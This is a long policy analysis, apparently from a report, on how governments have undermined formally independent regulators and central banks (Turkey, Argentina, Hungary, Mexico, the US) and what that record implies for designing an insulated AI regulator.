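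In *De facto independence after delegation*, Maggetti (2007) studied fewer agencies but looked more closely at how they worked. His indicators included how often officials met politicians, how often people moved between politics and the agency, and how far politicians influenced its budget and organization. Researchers generally have to get this information from the people involved, whose memories and interests may distort it. Maggetti concluded that strong legal protection was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

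Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, plotted independence in law against independence in practice for 16 regulators. BaFin and Sweden's competition authority were more independent than their statutes suggested, while Sweden's financial regulator was less so. The national rule of law cannot explain the difference between the two Swedish agencies, because it is the same for both. Overall, the relationship between legal and actual independence was weakly positive and not statistically significant, but 16 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect like the one Hanretty and Koop found.

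The most awkward finding for supporters of insulation is that regulators with stronger protections for their heads and board members had a larger share of appointees with ties to governing parties. In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) examined about 700 senior appointments to more than 100 regulators in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013, and checked whether each person had ties to a governing party, such as membership or a past candidacy. Such ties were present for 14 percent of appointees at agencies with the weakest protections and 35 percent at those with the strongest. After adjusting for the country and other factors, he estimated that the probability of an appointee having such ties rose from 3 percent at the lowest level of protection to 26 percent at the highest.

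Ennser-Jedenastik's explanation is that politicians care more about who runs a regulator when they cannot give it orders. The pattern suggests that some protections shift political pressure from dismissals to appointments. It does not prove that these appointees took instructions, and the share of such appointees ranges from half in Austria to none in Denmark or Finland. He also cites his earlier finding that strong legal independence protects agency heads with ties to opposition parties. A government that writes a strong statute for an AI regulator and appoints its allies to run it may therefore be able to keep influencing the regulator after losing an election.

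### How pressure gets around the law

A statute restrains politicians only if they face consequences for breaking it. Where courts are strong and voters expect politicians to leave regulators alone, a minister who sacks a regulator improperly risks a scandal and a lawsuit. Elsewhere, the same statute may give regulators no protection. This is a problem for anyone designing an AI regulator, because a legislature can hardly improve a country's respect for law in the year it might take to rewrite a statute.

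Much political pressure also breaks no rule. In *Agency Independence, Campaign Contributions, and Favoritism in US Federal Government Contracting*, Fazekas, Ferrali and Wachs (2023) imagine a political appointee praising a company over coffee and hinting to a career official that promotion may depend on the company getting its "fair share". They also report that a White House official under George W. Bush briefed appointees at the General Services Administration, a large government buyer, on using the agency's resources for political ends. Only the agency's Public Buildings Service responded, and political appointees held two of its three most senior posts.

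Officials' hopes for their next job can also weaken their independence. A tester who expects to move to a ministry or a frontier developer has reason to avoid offending it, even if the tester is protected from removal. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) argues that formal safeguards work only if they shape the daily habits of staff, and that recruiting, motivating and keeping good people is a large part of independence.

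Recruitment can also make a regulator dependent on industry, even if it is independent of politicians. An AI regulator needs people who understand frontier models, and many of them work for the companies it would regulate. Gilardi and Maggetti report that the regulators most independent of industry took an active part in European networks, which gave them expertise and allies from outside the companies. In *Regulation after delegation*, Thatcher found that European regulators were fairly well insulated from party politics, but the evidence on their ties to business was more mixed.

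Even a regulator free of political control can fail. Gilardi and Maggetti give the example of Britain's Financial Services Authority, which had more than 2,500 employees and was independent in law and in practice. Critics still blamed its light-touch regulation for failing to prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

### Does independence make officials treat companies more evenly?

Most of this research is about whether regulators escape political control, not whether companies then get fairer treatment. Studies of results usually measure effects on the wider economy. For example, political scientist Guidi's article *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (LSE, 2015) reports that national competition agencies' independence had no significant effect on foreign investment or inflation. Guidi allows that actual independence might matter where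 formal independence did not. A regulator could also persecute one company for years without visibly affecting inflation.

Two studies of US government purchasing address the question more directly. *Partisan Procurement* (Dahlström, Fazekas and Lewis, 2021) analysed federal contracts from 2003 to 2015. The working-paper version, *Agency Design, Favoritism and Procurement in the United States*, covers almost 550,000 contracts, each worth more than $150,000. The estimated probability that an agency used a non-competitive procedure and received only one bid was 16 percent in independent commissions, 35 percent in bureaus within departments and 48 percent in department-wide offices, such as a secretary's office.

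An uncompetitive contract isn't necessarily corrupt, since sometimes only one company makes what the government needs. Departments and commissions also buy different things. The researchers adjusted for the type of purchase, its value and many other factors, and got consistent results when they compared only closely matched contracts. They also found signs of political influence that differences in what agencies buy would not easily explain. Around presidential elections, the more politicized agencies awarded more uncompetitive contracts in battleground states. When Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush in 2009, those agencies changed their suppliers more than insulated ones did.

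Fazekas and colleagues linked a similar set of contracts to political donations by companies' employees, as a stand-in for the companies' own politics. They combined seven warning signs, such as a single bid or an unadvertised contract, into a measure of the risk of favouritism. An increase in donations from $10,000 to $5 million was associated with a rise in risk of about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the agencies least insulated from politics, the same increase in donations was associated with a further rise of a third of a standard deviation. Donations to the president's party had more effect than donations to the opposition.

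Larger contracts require more senior approval, so the researchers could also compare purchases just above and below the thresholds where political appointees become involved. Donors' contracts showed relatively more signs of favouritism when an appointee took part. This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of agencies because it points to appointees as the channel for political influence.

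Both studies support insulating decisions about particular companies, but they examine government purchasing rather than licensing or investigations. They also measure favours rather than punishment, and an opposition donor who gains less than a friend of the president has not necessarily suffered retaliation. The Commerce Department's open handling of steel and aluminium exemptions suggests that independence may not be the only remedy.

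A better test would be to follow a regulator before and after a change in its independence, and check whether it began investigating critics of the government more often than comparable companies. The Federal Trade Commission may provide such a test after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

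## What does the record of central banks show?

Researchers have studied central banks more than any other kind of independent body. A central bank sets short-term interest rates, and most democracies bar elected politicians from directing those decisions. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (or Fed), also has its own income, and the president can remove its governors only for cause. Both protections would be useful to an AI regulator.

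### Why governments tied their own hands

The usual argument for independent central banks applies even when politicians are honest and competent. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a well-meaning government can leave the public worse off by choosing the best policy at each moment. In their main example, inflation lowers unemployment only when inflation is higher than people expected. One explanation is that workers and employers agree on wages in advance. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper and companies hire more.

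An example with invented numbers shows how the problem arises. Suppose unemployment is 5 percent when people predict inflation correctly, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers it by half a point. Suppose also that the harm to the public is 16 times the unemployment rate plus the square of the inflation rate.

| Inflation people expect | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
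| 0% | 0% | 5% | 80 |
| 0% | 4% | 3% | 64 |
| 4% | 4% | 5% | 96 |
| 4% | 0% | 7% | 112 |

If people expect stable prices, the government can cut the harm from 80 to 64 by creating 4 percent inflation. But people can work this out, so they expect 4 percent and ask for higher wages. Unemployment goes back to 5 percent and the harm rises to 96. The government can't simply stop, because zero inflation would now push unemployment up to 7 percent. The country is left with inflation and no extra jobs, and would have been better off if its government had been unable to create inflation. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the best plan stops being the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

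Kydland and Prescott wanted fixed rules, which do not require an independent central bank. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example, a banker who gives unemployment a weight of 4 instead of 16 would choose 1 percent inflation. People would expect that rate, and the harm by the public's own measure would be 81. But after a large shock, such as a jump in oil prices, this banker would keep prices stable and let employment swing too much, so Rogoff's ideal banker still gives some weight to employment.

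Two of Kydland and Prescott's other examples are closer to AI. In one, a government would do best to cancel the patent on an invention once it exists and let everyone use it, but then fewer people would invent things. Similarly, a government may be tempted to impose new terms on a developer that has already spent billions on training a model, which is the risk to investment that Jamison describes. In the other example, people build houses on a flood plain because they know that the government will then have to protect them with levees. A developer might likewise release a risky model, believing that officials won't dare withdraw a product that millions of people use. An insulated regulator could make the threat of withdrawal more believable.

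Kydland and Prescott assume a government that shares the public's goals. Their argument explains why such a government might want to limit its own discretion, but it hardly applies to a spiteful one.

### Does independence keep inflation down?

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) built the best-known index of central banks' formal independence. They coded 16 features of the law in 72 countries, including how governments appoint and dismiss the bank's head, who controls monetary policy, and whether the bank may lend to the government. Limits on lending, which have no real counterpart in AI oversight, make up half of their weighted index. Stronger legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where inflation was higher if governments replaced the bank's head more often.

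Alesina and Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged about 3 percent inflation, while New Zealand, which had the least independent one, averaged more than 7 percent. Independence showed no clear relation to growth or unemployment, so lower inflation did not seem to require slower growth or higher unemployment.

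Other economists doubted that independence caused low inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that a strong financial sector, which loses money from inflation, can bring a country both low inflation and an independent central bank to maintain it. Campillo and Miron (1997) found that independence explained little of the variation in inflation across 62 countries after they controlled for other factors, such as openness to trade. Inflation can also affect independence. Romelli (2021) tracked central bank laws in 154 countries from 1972 to 2017 and found that governments often reform their central banks after high inflation.

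Klomp and de Haan (2010) combined the results of 59 studies and found a link between central bank independence and lower inflation, even after correcting for signs that published research exaggerates it. In *Central Bank Independence in the World: A New Dataset*, Garriga added almost 100 countries that earlier researchers had usually left out, and found that the strength of the link depends heavily on which countries are in the sample.

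Central bank independence probably helps keep inflation down, at least in rich countries. But economists have argued about this for more than 30 years, even with good data on a single number that every country publishes. The first AI regulators are unlikely to produce clearer evidence.

### From analysts' reports to Nixon's tapes

A central bank's statute does not show whether politicians are pressuring the bank, so Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, searched analysts' reports on 118 countries for mentions of such pressure and noted whether the bank reportedly gave in. About 10 percent of the banks faced pressure in an average year between 2010 and 2018. Binder (2024), in the chapter *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence*, put the share that had faced it at least once since 2010 at about 39 percent. Analysts miss pressure that stays private, so the true figures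 are probably higher.

*Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* used machine learning to classify more than 9,000 analysts' reports. It found that populist governments put more public pressure on central banks and won more concessions on interest rates, often without changing the law.

Historians can study US presidents in more detail because archives hold the presidents' daily schedules. *Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) uses the schedules from 1933 to 2016 to identify more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had 6.

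Many of these conversations were presumably innocent, since a president has good reason to consult the Fed in a recession. Drechsel therefore concentrates on late 1971, when Nixon was preparing for re-election. Nixon believed that a weak economy had cost him the 1960 election. He met the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, a friend whom he had appointed, 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971, compared with a long-run average of about 3 presidential contacts a quarter. "War is going to be declared if he doesn't come around some," Nixon told an adviser on one of his secret tapes in February 1972, after hearing that Burns was optimistic about the economy.

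Burns wrote in his diary that he had reassured Nixon about the money supply, though he did not confess to helping him. Votes on the Fed's rate-setting committee also suggest that Burns helped Nixon. Before the 1972 election, 20 of the 22 dissenting votes were for tighter policy than the committee adopted. Between the election and Nixon's resignation, 12 of 17 were for easier policy. The economist Robert Hetzel offers a more innocent explanation. He argues that Burns blamed inflation on things like union power, not monetary policy. If so, Burns may have thought that low interest rates would do little harm.

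Drechsel used a statistical model to separate political pressure from other reasons for meetings. He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7 percent over the next decade. He found little sign that such pressure helps the economy grow. The range of uncertainty is wide, and the model assumes that pressure lowers interest rates and raises prices in the first two quarters. The estimates therefore help gauge how large and lasting the price rise is, but they can't independently confirm that pressure causes one.

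Nixon could apply this pressure without dismissing Burns or changing the law. Burns's diary stayed private until 2008, and a company seeking relief from retaliation could not wait that long for evidence.

### The Fed under open attack

President Trump has been much more open about what he wants. He repeatedly attacked Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, for not cutting rates, and called him a moron and a knucklehead, according to The Standard's *Warsh Fed holds rates steady Trump says Its all right Whatever*. Trump argued that lower rates would help the housing market, boost the economy and make government borrowing cheaper.

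The Justice Department also tried to investigate Powell over his testimony about a building renovation (Rugaber, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*, 2026). A judge threw out the subpoenas, and the department later dropped the case. In August 2025, Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor appointed by President Biden, over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denies. The Supreme Court let her stay while the litigation continued, and the White House then set up a committee to consider dismissing her again. In November she declined to appear before it (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026).

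So far Trump has not got the low rates he wants. He chose Kevin Warsh to replace Powell as chair, but in September 2026 Warsh led a unanimous vote for the first rate increase in three years (Mueller, *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates*, 2026). Trump called the Fed's board "very hostile" and "a bunch of politicians" (*TIME Reports Federal Reserve Raises Rates Under New Chair Kevin Warsh*, 2026), but he "stopped short of faulting" Warsh (Ruberry, *Trump backs Fed’s Warsh following rate hike*, 2026). In October the Fed left rates unchanged. Cook dissented for the first time because she wanted another increase (Irwin, *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*, 2026).

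This is good evidence that the Fed can still defy a president, though it might have raised rates sooner or further if nobody had pressured it. Trump's attacks also turned a dispute about a policy that affects everyone into a threat to particular officials. The president may have proper grounds to remove Cook if she did commit fraud, but her lawyers call the accusation a pretext. Other officials watching her case have to guess what might happen to them if they dissent, much as other AI developers did when the Pentagon designated Anthropic.

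### Interest rates can't single out a critic

The Fed can't set one interest rate for the president's friends and another for his critics. Studies of inflation therefore don't test whether independence prevents retaliation. At most, they show that some officials can resist a president who badly wants a different decision.

Central banks also face a much simpler bias than an AI regulator would. Politicians nearly always want lower rates, so appointing a banker who favors higher rates helps offset that pressure. An AI regulator could face pressure to be lenient with one company and harsh with another. Appointing an unusually cautious head might make it harder to approve a political ally's dangerous model, but it would also give a hostile president more excuses to block a critic's model.

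A central bank's results are also easier to judge than an AI regulator's. The Fed aims for 2 percent inflation, and government statisticians publish the actual figure every month. In October 2026 Warsh admitted that inflation had been above the goal for close to six years (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). Critics can use that figure against the Fed without seeing secret evidence. If an AI regulator approved models for six years without a disaster, nobody could easily tell whether it had been careful or lucky.

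Investors give central banks some protection too. If they expect a compliant Fed to allow inflation, they may demand higher interest on long-term government debt, so a president who bullies the Fed risks making government borrowing more expensive. A president who blocked one developer's model would face no such penalty, and shares in that developer's competitors might rise.

### Bank supervision is a closer match

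Many central banks also supervise individual banks. Supervisors examine a bank's books, judge its management and can restrict its business. Like AI testers, they make decisions about specific companies, often using evidence that outsiders can't see. US banks generally aren't allowed to publish their supervisory ratings, so a bank that suspects unfair treatment has trouble complaining publicly.

The time-inconsistency argument also applies here, and Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* uses bank regulation as one of its examples. A government may promise to let reckless banks fail but then rescue them because a collapse would hurt depositors and other banks.

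Politicians have interfered in supervision. In 1987 five US senators met with regulators who were examining Lincoln Savings and Loan. Charles Keating, whose company owned Lincoln, had raised about $1.3 million for the senators' campaigns and causes. Lincoln failed two years later and cost taxpayers more than $2 billion. The senators said they were helping a constituent, which is a normal part of their job and hard to distinguish from asking regulators for a favour.

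Studies of larger samples have found similar patterns. Brown and Dinç (2005) studied large banks in 21 emerging markets and found that governments were much less likely to close or take over a failing bank just before an election than just after one. In the United States, Lambert (2019) estimated that regulators were about 45 percent less likely to take enforcement action against banks that lobbied. Lambert also found that these banks were riskier, so the difference can't be explained by safer banks lobbying more. The delays before elections point to political interference, while the lobbying results look more like regulatory capture. Neither study measures whether supervisors punish a bank for criticizing the government.

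The dispute over "debanking" is more directly about punishment, though the alleged victims are usually a bank's customers. Critics accuse officials of pressing banks to close the accounts of lawful businesses or political opponents. In 2013, under President Obama, the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks that processed payments for fraudulent merchants. Critics said its real aim was to cut off payday lenders and gun dealers. The inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many US banks, concluded in 2015 that the agency had played only a small part. But the inspector general also found that the FDIC's lists of risky merchants had led some bankers to think it wanted them to drop such customers.

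The crypto industry made a similar complaint about the Biden administration after the FDIC asked about two dozen banks in 2022 and 2023 to pause or hold back on crypto activities. Several crypto companies collapsed in those years, so the agency also had an ordinary safety reason for caution. Banks also close accounts for their own reasons, such as suspected money laundering, and the law often stops them from explaining why, so a customer may never learn whether an official influenced the decision.

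Much of the argument is about "reputation risk", the danger that a bank will suffer from dealing with an unpopular customer. Almost any controversial customer can pose it. The New York regulator in *NRA v. Vullo* urged banks as well as insurers to consider this risk in dealing with the National Rifle Association. In August 2025 President Trump ordered federal bank regulators to remove the concept from their guidance and to look for banks that had dropped customers over politics or religion. Removing the concept takes away a vague ground for pressure, but looking for such banks gives officials a new reason to investigate, which a future administration could use selectively.

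The United States has more than 4,000 banks, and they report capital and loan losses on standard forms, so researchers such as Lambert have been able to check whether supervisors treated similar banks differently. There are too few frontier developers for a study like that.

### What an AI regulator could borrow

The most useful idea is probably the division of labour between politicians and officials. Congress tells the Fed to pursue stable prices and high employment, and the Fed decides which interest rate will achieve them. The same split could work for AI, but testers might favour a company by choosing a test that a rival's model is bound to fail, whereas the Fed can't favour a company by choosing a different price index. An AI regulator would therefore need to choose its test methods before it knew whose model it would test next.

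The Fed's voting rules would also suit an AI regulator fairly well. Five of the 12 votes on its rate-setting committee belong to presidents of regional Federal Reserve banks, whom the US president does not appoint. Even a chair loyal to the president has to persuade other members. An AI regulator would, however, need a faster procedure for emergencies.

It would be risky to assume that an AI regulator could get the Fed's legal and political standing. Even the Fed has that standing mainly for interest rates. In February 2025 Trump issued an executive order placing independent agencies under closer White House supervision. The order exempted the Fed's monetary policy but covered its supervision of banks, the part of its work that most resembles AI oversight.

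If Posen is right that central banks stay independent partly because a powerful financial sector wants low inflation, an AI regulator would need supporters with a similar stake in its independence. A developer out of favour would want an impartial regulator, but a developer with friends in the White House might prefer to keep things as they are. The two might swap positions after an election, so neither would be a dependable ally. Companies that build products on several developers' models might be more reliable, because they lose money whenever the government suddenly takes one of those models away.

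## How have governments taken apart independent bodies?

Governments have overcome strong formal protections for independent bodies by dismissing the people in charge, reorganizing the office to cut their terms short, or abolishing it. The Federal Reserve has so far resisted a hostile president. None of these bodies regulated AI, and most of the disputes were about policy rather than hurting a company. But a president who can remove a central bank governor for refusing to cut interest rates could also remove an AI tester for refusing to fail a model built by one of the president's critics.

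### Turkey: dismissal by decree

Turkey made its central bank independent after a financial crisis in 2001, and the bank's law promises it "absolute autonomy" in carrying out its duties. According to *When Erdoğan decides, law is null and void* (mustafa, 2019), an article from a Turkish free-expression campaign, a governor could be dismissed only for breaking rules on outside work and investments or for being unable to do the job.

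Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, has long argued that high interest rates cause inflation, while most economists think they reduce it. He could act on this belief without repealing the central bank's law, because a 2018 decree let him appoint and dismiss the bank's governors, and a rule from the country's state of emergency let him remove senior officials for missing their institution's targets. On July 6, 2019, he dismissed the governor, Murat Çetinkaya, who had refused to cut rates. "He didn't do what was necessary," Erdoğan said (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). The lira fell 3 percent against the dollar on the next trading day.

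Erdoğan then extended his control to the bank's staff. A month later the bank removed more than ten senior officials, including its chief economist, as Central Banking's *Erdoğan sidelines senior central bank officials* reported. Another decree dropped the requirement that deputy governors have ten years of professional experience, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Turkey Revokes Experience Requirement for Central Bank Deputy Governor*.

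Erdoğan dismissed the next governor in November 2020. He dismissed the one after that, Naci Ağbal, in March 2021, two days after Ağbal raised rates. The lira slid 13 percent, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkish lira volatile after central bank deputy head removed* (2021). Ağbal's replacement, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, was a former member of parliament for the governing party who had defended Erdoğan's theory in newspaper columns.

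Even Kavcıoğlu resisted cutting rates for a few months. According to *Exchange Rate and Inflation Under Weak Monetary Policy* (Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Lee, 2022), Erdoğan publicly called for a cut in August 2021, and the bank's rate-setting committee refused, promising to keep rates above inflation. It broke the promise a month later, when inflation was above 19 percent. In October Erdoğan removed two deputy governors and another committee member. By December the committee had cut rates by five percentage points.

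At the lira's low point that month, a dollar cost more than twice as many lira as it had before the first cut. Official inflation reached 36 percent by the end of the year and 80 percent by August 2022. The rate cuts also failed to give Erdoğan cheap loans, because lenders expected more inflation and charged more for long-term credit.

Prices rose in much of the world in 2022, so the dismissals do not explain all of this inflation. But Gürkaynak and colleagues make a good case that political pressure, rather than a need to finance the government, had weakened Turkish policy. Public debt fell from about 40 percent of GDP in 2010 to about 28 percent in 2017. They also show that the bank had given in long before the first dismissal in 2019. To control inflation, a central bank normally has to raise rates by more than inflation has risen, and they estimate that Turkey's bank stopped doing this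 around 2010. It sometimes made borrowing more expensive through little-used lending facilities to avoid angering the government by raising the official rate.

*Erosion of Central Bank independence in Turkey* (Demiralp Yılankaya and Demiralp Cuda, 2019) likewise found that Turkey's central bank gave in to pressure while the law still guaranteed its right to choose its own tools. Anyone watching only for a dismissal would have noticed the problem almost a decade late.

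Investors' reactions were also an unreliable warning. *Central Bank Independence and stock market outcomes* (2023) measured how Turkish shares moved around five rounds of dismissals between 2019 and 2021. The results were mixed for the first two rounds and clearly negative only for the last three.

The courts took even longer to act. In June 2024, almost five years after Çetinkaya's dismissal, the Constitutional Court published a ruling in a case brought by the main opposition party. The ruling annulled the president's power to dismiss central bank governors early but gave parliament another year to write a new law, as Business Recorder reported. The justice minister insisted that the president's powers were unaffected, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Top court's ruling won't affect presidential powers, says minister*. Erdoğan had already changed course by then. From June 2023 he allowed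 the bank to raise its main rate from 8.5 to 50 percent, though annual inflation was still 75 percent a year later.

### Argentina: a reinstatement that lasted three weeks

In December 2009 President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner ordered Argentina's central bank to hand over $6.6 billion of its $48 billion in reserves to pay government debt. A government can reasonably prefer spending reserves to borrowing at high interest, but the bank was legally autonomous, and its president, Martín Redrado, refused. He said that only Congress could remove him.

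Argentina's government asked Redrado, the central bank chief, to resign on January 6, 2010, and dismissed him by emergency decree the next day, alleging misconduct. He had eight months left in his term, according to Central Banking's *Argentine president fires Redrado*. On January 8 a federal judge suspended the dismissal and the order to hand over the reserves, and Redrado returned to work, as AP's *Judge blocks bid to fire Argentine bank chief* reported. Argentine bonds, shares and the peso all weakened during the dispute.

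The court acted quickly, but Redrado still resigned at the end of January. The cabinet chief refused to accept the resignation and said that a new decree would complete the sacking (MercoPress, 2010). The reserves stayed blocked for a while because a court had ruled that the president needed Congress's approval. The government then repealed the disputed decree and moved the money under a new arrangement. An appeals court decided that the original lawsuit no longer had a purpose, which freed the reserves, according to the law firm Marval. A company that wins an order against one measure could lose its protection in the same way if officials withdraw the measure and issue another.

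### Hungary: a new office for the same job

Hungary's data protection commissioner enforced privacy law against companies and the state. András Jóri began a six-year term in September 2008. Parliament could remove him early only by a two-thirds vote, and only for a conflict of interest, inability to do the job, or serious failings such as neglect or a criminal conviction.

The government ended his term through a new constitution, without accusing him of anything. The constitution took effect on January 1, 2012, and a transitional clause ended his term the day before. A new authority took over his duties and unfinished cases, and the president appointed Attila Péterfalvi, the prime minister's choice, to lead it for nine years. On paper this was an improvement, because the new law banned anyone from giving the authority instructions, and an index like Gilardi's gives a higher score for a longer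 term.

The European Commission sued Hungary in the European Court of Justice. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), Hungary argued that EU law protected the work of the office and not the person doing it, that a state may choose a new model for its regulator, and that Jóri had not wanted to lead the new authority. The court agreed that Hungary could change the model, but held that it had to let Jóri finish his term. Otherwise any regulator might fear a convenient reorganization and slip into "prior compliance", doing what the government wanted without waiting for an order. The risk of political influence was enough to break EU law, so the judges did not ask whether Péterfalvi had favoured anyone.

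The ruling came 27 months after Jóri left, when his original term had less than six months left. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal* concluded that he should get his job back, but Péterfalvi stayed. Hungary had already told the court that removing Péterfalvi early would violate the new authority's independence. A government that moves quickly can therefore use the rules against political interference to protect its own appointee.

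Outsiders can't easily condemn a reorganization, because governments often have good reasons to merge or redesign offices. The European court's test is useful because it does not depend on motives. Under the test, the head of the old office should normally keep the job if the new office has the same duties. The Trump administration's 2025 overhaul of the Commerce Department's AI testing office could not have failed this test, because no statute gave the office's director a fixed term.

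### Mexico: abolition by a constitutional majority

Mexico's constitution provided for autonomous bodies to oversee competition, telecommunications, energy, education, social policy and access to public information. In February 2024 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador proposed abolishing seven of them. He argued that they were expensive and inefficient and protected an oligarchy's interests, according to the Wilson Center's *Mexico's 2024 Constitutional Reforms* (2024).

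Abolishing Mexico's independent oversight bodies required the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and a majority of state legislatures. The lower house approved it by 347 votes to 128. The ruling coalition was then one vote short of two-thirds in the Senate, according to PYMNTS's *Mexican Lawmakers Advance Controversial Plan to Dissolve Independent Oversight Bodies*, but the Senate passed it by 86 votes to 42, exactly the majority needed (Mexico News Daily). The amendments took effect on December 21, 2024, under the new president, Claudia Sheinbaum.

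This case differs from the Turkish and Hungarian ones because the government proposed the change openly, ten months in advance, and followed the procedure for amending the constitution. Its supporters can fairly call this democratic accountability, since a large elected majority decided it no longer wanted these bodies. But most AI regulators would be created by ordinary statute, which a bare majority could repeal.

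Mexico transferred its telecommunications regulator's powers to an agency in the executive branch, according to Access Partnership's *What the abolition of Mexico’s telecoms and competition regulators means* (2024). Legislators amended the reform bill to add a new competition authority. The 2025 laws that carried out the reform set up a telecommunications commission inside the agency.

Companies that challenge Mexico's competition authority in court cannot have its decisions suspended while the case is pending, as the National Law Review's *Mexico Proposes Overhaul of Competition Authority in Constitutional Amendment* (2024) explains. Mexico had a similar rule for the old regulators, to stop big companies from using lawsuits to delay decisions. That made sense when the regulators were independent, but if a politically controlled regulator wanted to punish a company, the same rule would force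 the company to comply before a court had ruled. It is too early to tell whether Mexico's new bodies treat companies less fairly than the old ones did.

### The United States since 2025

President Trump's order of February 2025 brought independent agencies under White House review. The order argues that officials with vast power should answer to an elected president (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must now send significant draft rules to the White House before publishing them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump executive order puts independent agencies on a leash* welcomed the change, arguing that these agencies had issued costly rules without the scrutiny that other agencies face.

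Reviewing general rules is mostly policy direction, which insulation does not have to prevent, but other parts of the order could affect individual cases. Where the law allows, the White House budget director may forbid an agency to spend money on particular "activities, functions, projects, or objects", which might include an investigation of a company friendly to the administration. The order also makes the president's and attorney general's legal opinions binding on all executive branch employees, so the attorney general could overrule an AI tester who believed that the law did not permit blocking a certain model. Each agency must also have a White House liaison in a post reserved for political appointees.

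Trump then dismissed Democratic members of several commissions, including Rebecca Slaughter at the FTC. He left the FTC's Democratic seats empty, so only Republicans remained. He also dismissed members of the agencies that handle job discrimination, product safety and the rights of federal employees, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

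The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is probably the closest existing model for an AI licensing body, because its experts decide whether particular companies may use a dangerous technology. Its statute allows the president to remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member whose term ran until 2029, without giving any of these reasons. The White House said organizations work better when their leaders work toward the same goals. Although the commission still had a quorum and nobody has shown that it treated any company differently afterwards, the remaining members had learned that their terms might not protect them.

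An AI testing office would produce measurements that politicians may dislike, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does. On August 1, 2025, the bureau reported weak job growth for July and lowered its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Within hours, Trump dismissed the bureau's head, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the numbers were rigged. The revisions were unusually large and raised fair questions about the bureau's surveys, but it revises its figures every month as late responses arrive. McEntarfer had a four-year term but no protection against removal, so Trump needed no legal manoeuvre to dismiss her. Her deputy became acting head. The White House withdrew Trump's first nominee to replace her, the economist E.J. Antoni, after he met resistance from economists and some senators.

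Dismissals can also leave a commission without a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to make decisions. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions, has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox, leaving two members, and the board could not decide cases for most of the year. The commission on job discrimination and the board that hears federal employees' appeals also went months without a quorum.

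If an AI regulator lost its quorum, the effect would depend on whether companies needed its approval to release a model. If they did, no company could release one, and the White House might offer exceptions to its friends. If companies could release models unless the regulator objected, dangerous models would go out unchecked. A law could reduce both risks by letting career staff keep applying the published tests until new members arrive.

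### Why Brazil's central bank held out

When Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva became Brazil's president in January 2023, the central bank's main interest rate was 13.75 percent. Its governor, Roberto Campos Neto, was an appointee of Jair Bolsonaro, whom Lula had just defeated. Lula attacked Campos Neto and the high rate for months. The bank did not start cutting the rate until August, after inflation had eased, and Campos Neto served his full term, until the end of 2024. Lula then replaced him with an ally, Gabriel Galípolo, under whom the bank nevertheless raised the rate to 15 percent by June 2025.

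Erdoğan and Lula wanted much the same thing. The most obvious difference between them was that Erdoğan could dismiss a governor by decree. Under a 2021 Brazilian law, a president needs an absolute majority of the Senate to remove a governor for poor performance, and Lula's allies were far from dominant there. The law also starts the governor's term halfway through the president's, so Lula knew he would get his own choice after two years and had less reason to start a fight over the law. This timing may be the best feature of the Brazilian design, because a president who can never expect any influence over a regulator has more to gain from destroying it.

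When Galípolo raised rates, inflation was above target and the currency had fallen sharply, so his reputation would have suffered if he had done what Lula wanted. The law cannot explain why he raised them.

### What to watch for

Most of these governments gave some warning. The table lists signs that an outsider could track for an AI regulator, with an innocent explanation for each.

| Sign | Where it appeared | Innocent explanation |
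|---|---|---|
| Vacant seats | FTC since 2025 | a slow or divided Senate |
| Acting head | Bureau of Labor Statistics | an ordinary gap between appointments |
| Budget cuts or new spending controls | White House order of 2025 | saving money |
| Transferred functions | Mexico's telecommunications regulator | removing duplication |
| Investigations or accusations against officials | Argentina; the Fed | real misconduct |
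| Removal of senior staff | Turkey, August 2019 | a new head choosing a team |
| Lower qualifications for top posts | Turkey's deputy governors | a wider choice of candidates |

Any one of these is weak evidence. The timing is usually more informative. Ağbal lost his job two days after raising rates, McEntarfer a few hours after publishing bad figures, and Redrado a day after refusing to resign. An observer should therefore keep a dated list of the regulator's decisions that displeased the government, next to a list of changes to its staff, budget and powers. If the changes keep following the unwelcome decisions, coincidence becomes less likely. Comparison with similar offices also helps. A 10% budget cut that falls only on the AI testers calls for more explanation than one applied to every agency, which may simply be meant to save money.

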